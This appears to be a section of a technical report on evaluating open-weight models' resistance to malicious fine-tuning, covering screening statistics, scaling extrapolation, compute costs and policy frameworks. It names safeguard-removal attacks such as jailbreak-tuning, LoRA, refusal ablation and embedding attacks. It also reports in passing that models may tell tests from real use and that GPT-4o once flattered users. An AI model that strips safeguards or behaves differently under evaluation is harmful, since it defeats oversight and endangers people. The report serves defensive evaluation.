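A claim that a defense withstands a certain attack budget covers every setting an attacker could choose within that budget. One successful attack disproves the claim for that model, but a failed search is much weaker evidence for it. If 40 randomly chosen settings all fail, the share of settings that would succeed could still be as high as 7% (the upper end of a 95% range). At that rate, an attacker would need about 14 attempts on average to succeed. TamperBench's search uses earlier trials to choose later settings, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

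Whether a failure carries over to a larger model is a separate matter. Suppose that 10% of defenses would work on a large model. Suppose also that 80% of those pass the small-model screen, and that 30% of the defenses that would fail on the large model pass it too. Then

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{failed screen}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.7} \approx 3\%,$$

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{passed screen}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 23\%.$$

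In this example the two results shift the odds by similar factors, 3.5 for a failure and 2.7 for a pass. A failure is more useful mainly because most defenses don't work. A defense that fails the screen almost certainly isn't worth testing further, while one that passes still has a 77% chance of failing on the large model. Undefended models give some extra reason to trust failures, since in most families the larger models learned more harmful behavior from the same data.

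Bad settings would weaken this argument. If they made half of the good defenses fail the screen, instead of a fifth, a failure would lower the chance that a defense works from 10% to only 7%. This worry is realistic because CTRL's published settings made the model lose much of its knowledge. A failure after tuning, such as Booster's against the strong attack, is much better evidence than a failure with the inventors' default settings.

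A defense could also improve with scale. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering set back the medical knowledge of larger models more than that of smaller ones, so a test at 61 million parameters would have understated its effect on larger models. TAR took away much of an 8-billion-parameter model's general ability. A larger model might have enough capacity to resist tampering and lose less of that ability, though that is speculation. Some defenses, such as SafeMoE, can't be screened on a dense model because they act on the routing between experts, which dense models don't have.

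The screen should eliminate a defense only if it does about as badly as no defense after tuning. A defense that fails narrowly, or whose design gives a specific reason to expect it to work better on larger models, should get one of the three places in the next stage.

An attack that fails on a small model may succeed on a larger one that is capable enough to learn it. The cipher attack, for example, failed on GPT-3.5 but succeeded on GPT-4. Although testers can safely use small models to discard most defenses, they shouldn't use them to discard attacks that might need a capable model.

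### Other sizes and a second family

Testers need to run the undefended baseline alongside the three best defenses on every new model, because undefended models' scores also change with size. If a defended model scores 0.1 higher at 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and the baseline has also risen by 0.1, the defense has not weakened. Testing the second family guards against an unusual first choice such as Gemma 2, whose larger versions learned less harmful behavior than its smaller ones.

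A useful test of order needs at least four checkpoints, because two random orders of four items match exactly one time in 24. If a developer carried forward only the best defense and the baseline, it could check only whether the defense beat the baseline on each model, and a useless defense would do so on all four models one time in 16. A report of rank agreement should therefore give the number of checkpoints and their scores as well as Kendall's $\tau$, so that readers can see which checkpoints were practically tied.

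To find the trend with size, subtract each defended model's harmfulness score from the baseline's at the same size. Call the difference the benefit, and fit a straight line to it against $x$, the number of doublings in size from 8 billion parameters. If each measured benefit has standard error $\sigma$, the line's standard error at a target size $x^*$ is

$$\text{SE}(x^*) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x^*-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}},$$

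where $n$ is the number of sizes tested and $\bar x$ their average. The uncertainty grows as the target moves away from the tested sizes. Suppose a defense has benefits of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.18 at 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with a standard error of 0.04.

| Target size | Predicted benefit | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.29 |
| 32 billion | 0.18 | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| 128 billion | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.24 |
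| 512 billion | 0.06 | −0.11 to 0.23 |

These results can't show whether the defense helps, hurts or does nothing at 512 billion parameters. A single direct measurement with the same standard error would give a range of plus or minus 0.08, less than half as wide as the range in the table. The table's range also assumes that the straight line continues, which tests at smaller sizes can't confirm. For a mixture of experts, the developer would have to make two predictions, one from total and one from active parameters, because nobody knows which count matters.

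The line is most reliable between the tested sizes. A developer releasing several sizes of one model could therefore attack the largest and smallest directly and use the line to estimate the tamper resistance of those in between, which is safer than testing only the small ones.

### What the full suite costs

The alternative to screening is to compare all seven defenses and the baseline at the size of the release. That takes 2,560 runs, the same number as the screen, but at 70 billion parameters each run needs 8.75 times as much compute.

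| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | 3,700 | 32,600 |
| Rent | $9,300 | $81,500 |
| Time on 64 GPUs | 2.4 days | 21 days |
| Rent if every run has 1,024 steps | $28,600 | $250,000 |

The staged procedure uses nearly twice as many runs but costs about 40% as much, because most of the runs are on small models. It also requires applying only one defense to the large model instead of seven.

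Neither option is close to exhaustive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes exhaustive tampering tests as computationally prohibitive, and TamperBench's search space is an example. It includes six run lengths, two learning-rate schedules and three chat formats, plus four ranks for the five attacks that use LoRA. With only ten learning rates, trying every combination takes 8,280 runs per checkpoint. At 70 billion parameters, those runs would cost about $264,000 for one checkpoint and $2.1 million for eight, even with the training data and the optimizer fixed.

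Several ways of cutting the cost lose different amounts of information.

| Reduction | Saving | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Test general ability before attacking | A quarter of the screen in the Llama tests | None, if the developer would reject such a model anyway |
| Test the model partway through long runs | About half the training steps | Matches a shorter run only if the learning rate is constant |
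| Stop when one trial breaks the defense | Large for weak defenses | The order of the defenses that failed |
| Use four attacks instead of eight | Half | The worst case, if a dropped attack is the strongest |
| Use 10 trials instead of 40 | Three quarters | Many successful attacks on strong defenses |

Testers can evaluate the model at each shorter length during a single run of 1,024 steps, instead of doing a separate run for each of the six lengths, which would take 2,000 steps in total. But if the learning rate follows a cosine schedule, its value at each step depends on the planned length, so the model at step 256 of a longer run differs from one trained for only 256 steps.

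Stopping early suits a screen that only has to decide which defenses to drop. If a share $p$ of settings breaks a defense, a search of at most 40 trials takes on average

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{40}}{p}$$

trials to find one or give up. That is 2 trials if half of the settings work and 17 if 5% do. Most of the saving therefore comes from weak defenses, and a strong one still gets a long search.

Running fewer trials on every checkpoint is the worst way to shrink the test because it makes the best defenses look better than they are. An undefended model breaks under many settings, so ten trials will nearly always find one that works. If only 5% of settings break a defended model, ten trials will find one 40% of the time, compared with 87% for 40 trials.

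Dropping attacks does less harm if the developer chooses carefully which ones to drop. A test of deliberate misuse can leave out the two harmless fine-tuning attacks. For the others, Hossain and colleagues report averages from 0.84 for competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning to 0.76 for the French-language and style-based attacks. A reduced set could keep the competing-objectives attack, full fine-tuning, LoRA and the trigger-phrase attack, which averaged 0.79.

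The pilot on larger models shows why one attack isn't enough. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning beat LoRA by 0.08 on Qwen3-8B but by only 0.02 on Qwen3-32B. The pilot's LoRA attack used different data from the main benchmark. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that researchers don't yet know which attack settings are redundant.

### Attacking the release candidate

The screening stages are for choosing a defense and can't establish how dangerous the released model will be, so testers also need to attack the release candidate itself. They should run all eight attacks on it, with 40 trials each, and repeat the most successful ones with different random seeds, because repeated runs of the same attack on TAR gave very different results.

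The test should also cover attacks without fine-tuning, such as refusal ablation and the embedding attack. Hossain and colleagues found the embedding attack comparatively mild on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but that is weak evidence about a much larger model. A single configuration adds only about as much compute as eight of the 320 runs.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the social enterprise Concordia AI, distinguishes four kinds of attacker. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks. Skilled developers have one machine and use LoRA and model-editing tools. Professional teams can do full fine-tuning, and well-resourced actors have proprietary data and budgets like a model developer's. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for anyone to download, so a model that resists only attackers with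 one machine can still be misused by them.

The eight attacks cover the skills of the first three groups fairly well. For well-resourced actors, the closest precedent is OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss (section 7).

Tests of general ability can't replace tests of dangerous skills. When Hossain and colleagues' attacks lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, math and live coding tasks also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. But changes in LAB-Bench scores, which measure biology research skills, were unrelated to changes in MMLU-Pro accuracy. A tampered model could therefore pass the utility limit after losing those skills, or fail it while keeping them. The release candidate needs separate tests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity after each successful attack.

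Memory makes this harder for the largest models. Counting only compute, 320 runs on Amazon's Ergo would cost about $8,000. But full fine-tuning needs so many graphics cards at once that a developer might have to run fewer of those trials than LoRA trials, and should then report the two sets of results separately.

### Extrapolation or direct testing?

Tests on small models are cheaper, and anyone can repeat them because the models and many of the test questions are public. A serious attack on a release candidate needs expert questions and training texts about dangerous subjects. The tester has to keep these secret, so outsiders can't check the work. The attack also creates a dangerous model that the developer must guard and delete, whereas a tampered 2-billion-parameter model can't give anyone much help in causing harm.

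Giving outside auditors access before release solves part of the secrecy problem. The Z.AI and Concordia AI framework calls for audits with full access to the weights and internal states, since auditors can't test tampering through a chat interface. It reserves the most intensive testing, including third-party audits, for models that exceed the best closed models, and accepts simplified evaluations for models well below that level. Extrapolating from small models makes most sense for these weaker models.

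For a model near the frontier, the developer's inability to recall it outweighs these advantages. *Open Technical Problems* contrasts two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

A direct test also costs little compared with the harm a mistaken release could cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that extrapolation would wrongly clear a model and direct testing would catch the error. A $10,200 test is then worth running if preventing that release is worth more than $204,000. Hazardous data and expert evaluators would raise the price, perhaps many times over, but the possible harm from a model that helps people make biological weapons is far larger.

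A staged release gives the developer time to learn more before releasing the weights, which can't be undone. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in July 2026, proposes monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders, with each stage widening access only when the evidence supports it. Hosted fine-tuning lets the developer watch what customers try, because they train the model on the developer's computers. *Open Technical Problems* notes that a developer using this stage to learn about misuse would want to leave the training data unrestricted. However, serious attackers might wait for the weights.

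### What developers and authorities require

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, since users can undo them by fine-tuning. They make no policy recommendations, but they warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They also note that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that most such efforts are voluntary.

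*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to examine the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning, but that researchers don't yet know how to estimate that harm rigorously.

A code of practice spells out the European Union's binding rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. According to the Z.AI and Concordia AI framework, providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That rule may help with companies that adapt models for sale, but a person who secretly removes safeguards is unlikely to report it, so the original developer's tests remain the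 main protection.

Z.AI and Concordia AI go further in their voluntary recommendations, calling worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They also argue that thresholds for dangerous capabilities should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because developers can't monitor the use of open models or withdraw access to them. Under their recommendations, a model qualifies for full release only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and its maliciously fine-tuned versions. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

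Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, applies the same standards to open, API-only and closed releases. Verdict reports that Meta assessed its open-weight Muse Glimmer for release under this framework. For an earlier open model, Code World Model, Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its testing because it assumed that a potential attacker wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. As the four kinds of attacker show, that assumption is weak because one expert can do the fine-tuning for everyone else.

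OpenAI ran tampering attacks on gpt-oss before releasing it, and Wallace and colleagues report that their results contributed to the decision to release. Such testing seems to be rare. *Open Technical Problems* examined the documentation of the ten most downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025, one from each developer. Only gpt-oss came with published tampering tests, and none of the ten mentioned training for tamper resistance. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

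The closest thing to a rule about relying on earlier results is the list of changes that should trigger new tests in Z.AI and Concordia AI's framework. The list covers changes to training data, post-training, architecture, tool use and agentic abilities, and the form of release, but not the number of parameters. A developer that trained a larger model with the same recipe could therefore conclude that the smaller model's results still apply. Elsewhere, the framework advises developers to plan for a safety gap that widens with scale, which is a good reason to add model size to the list.
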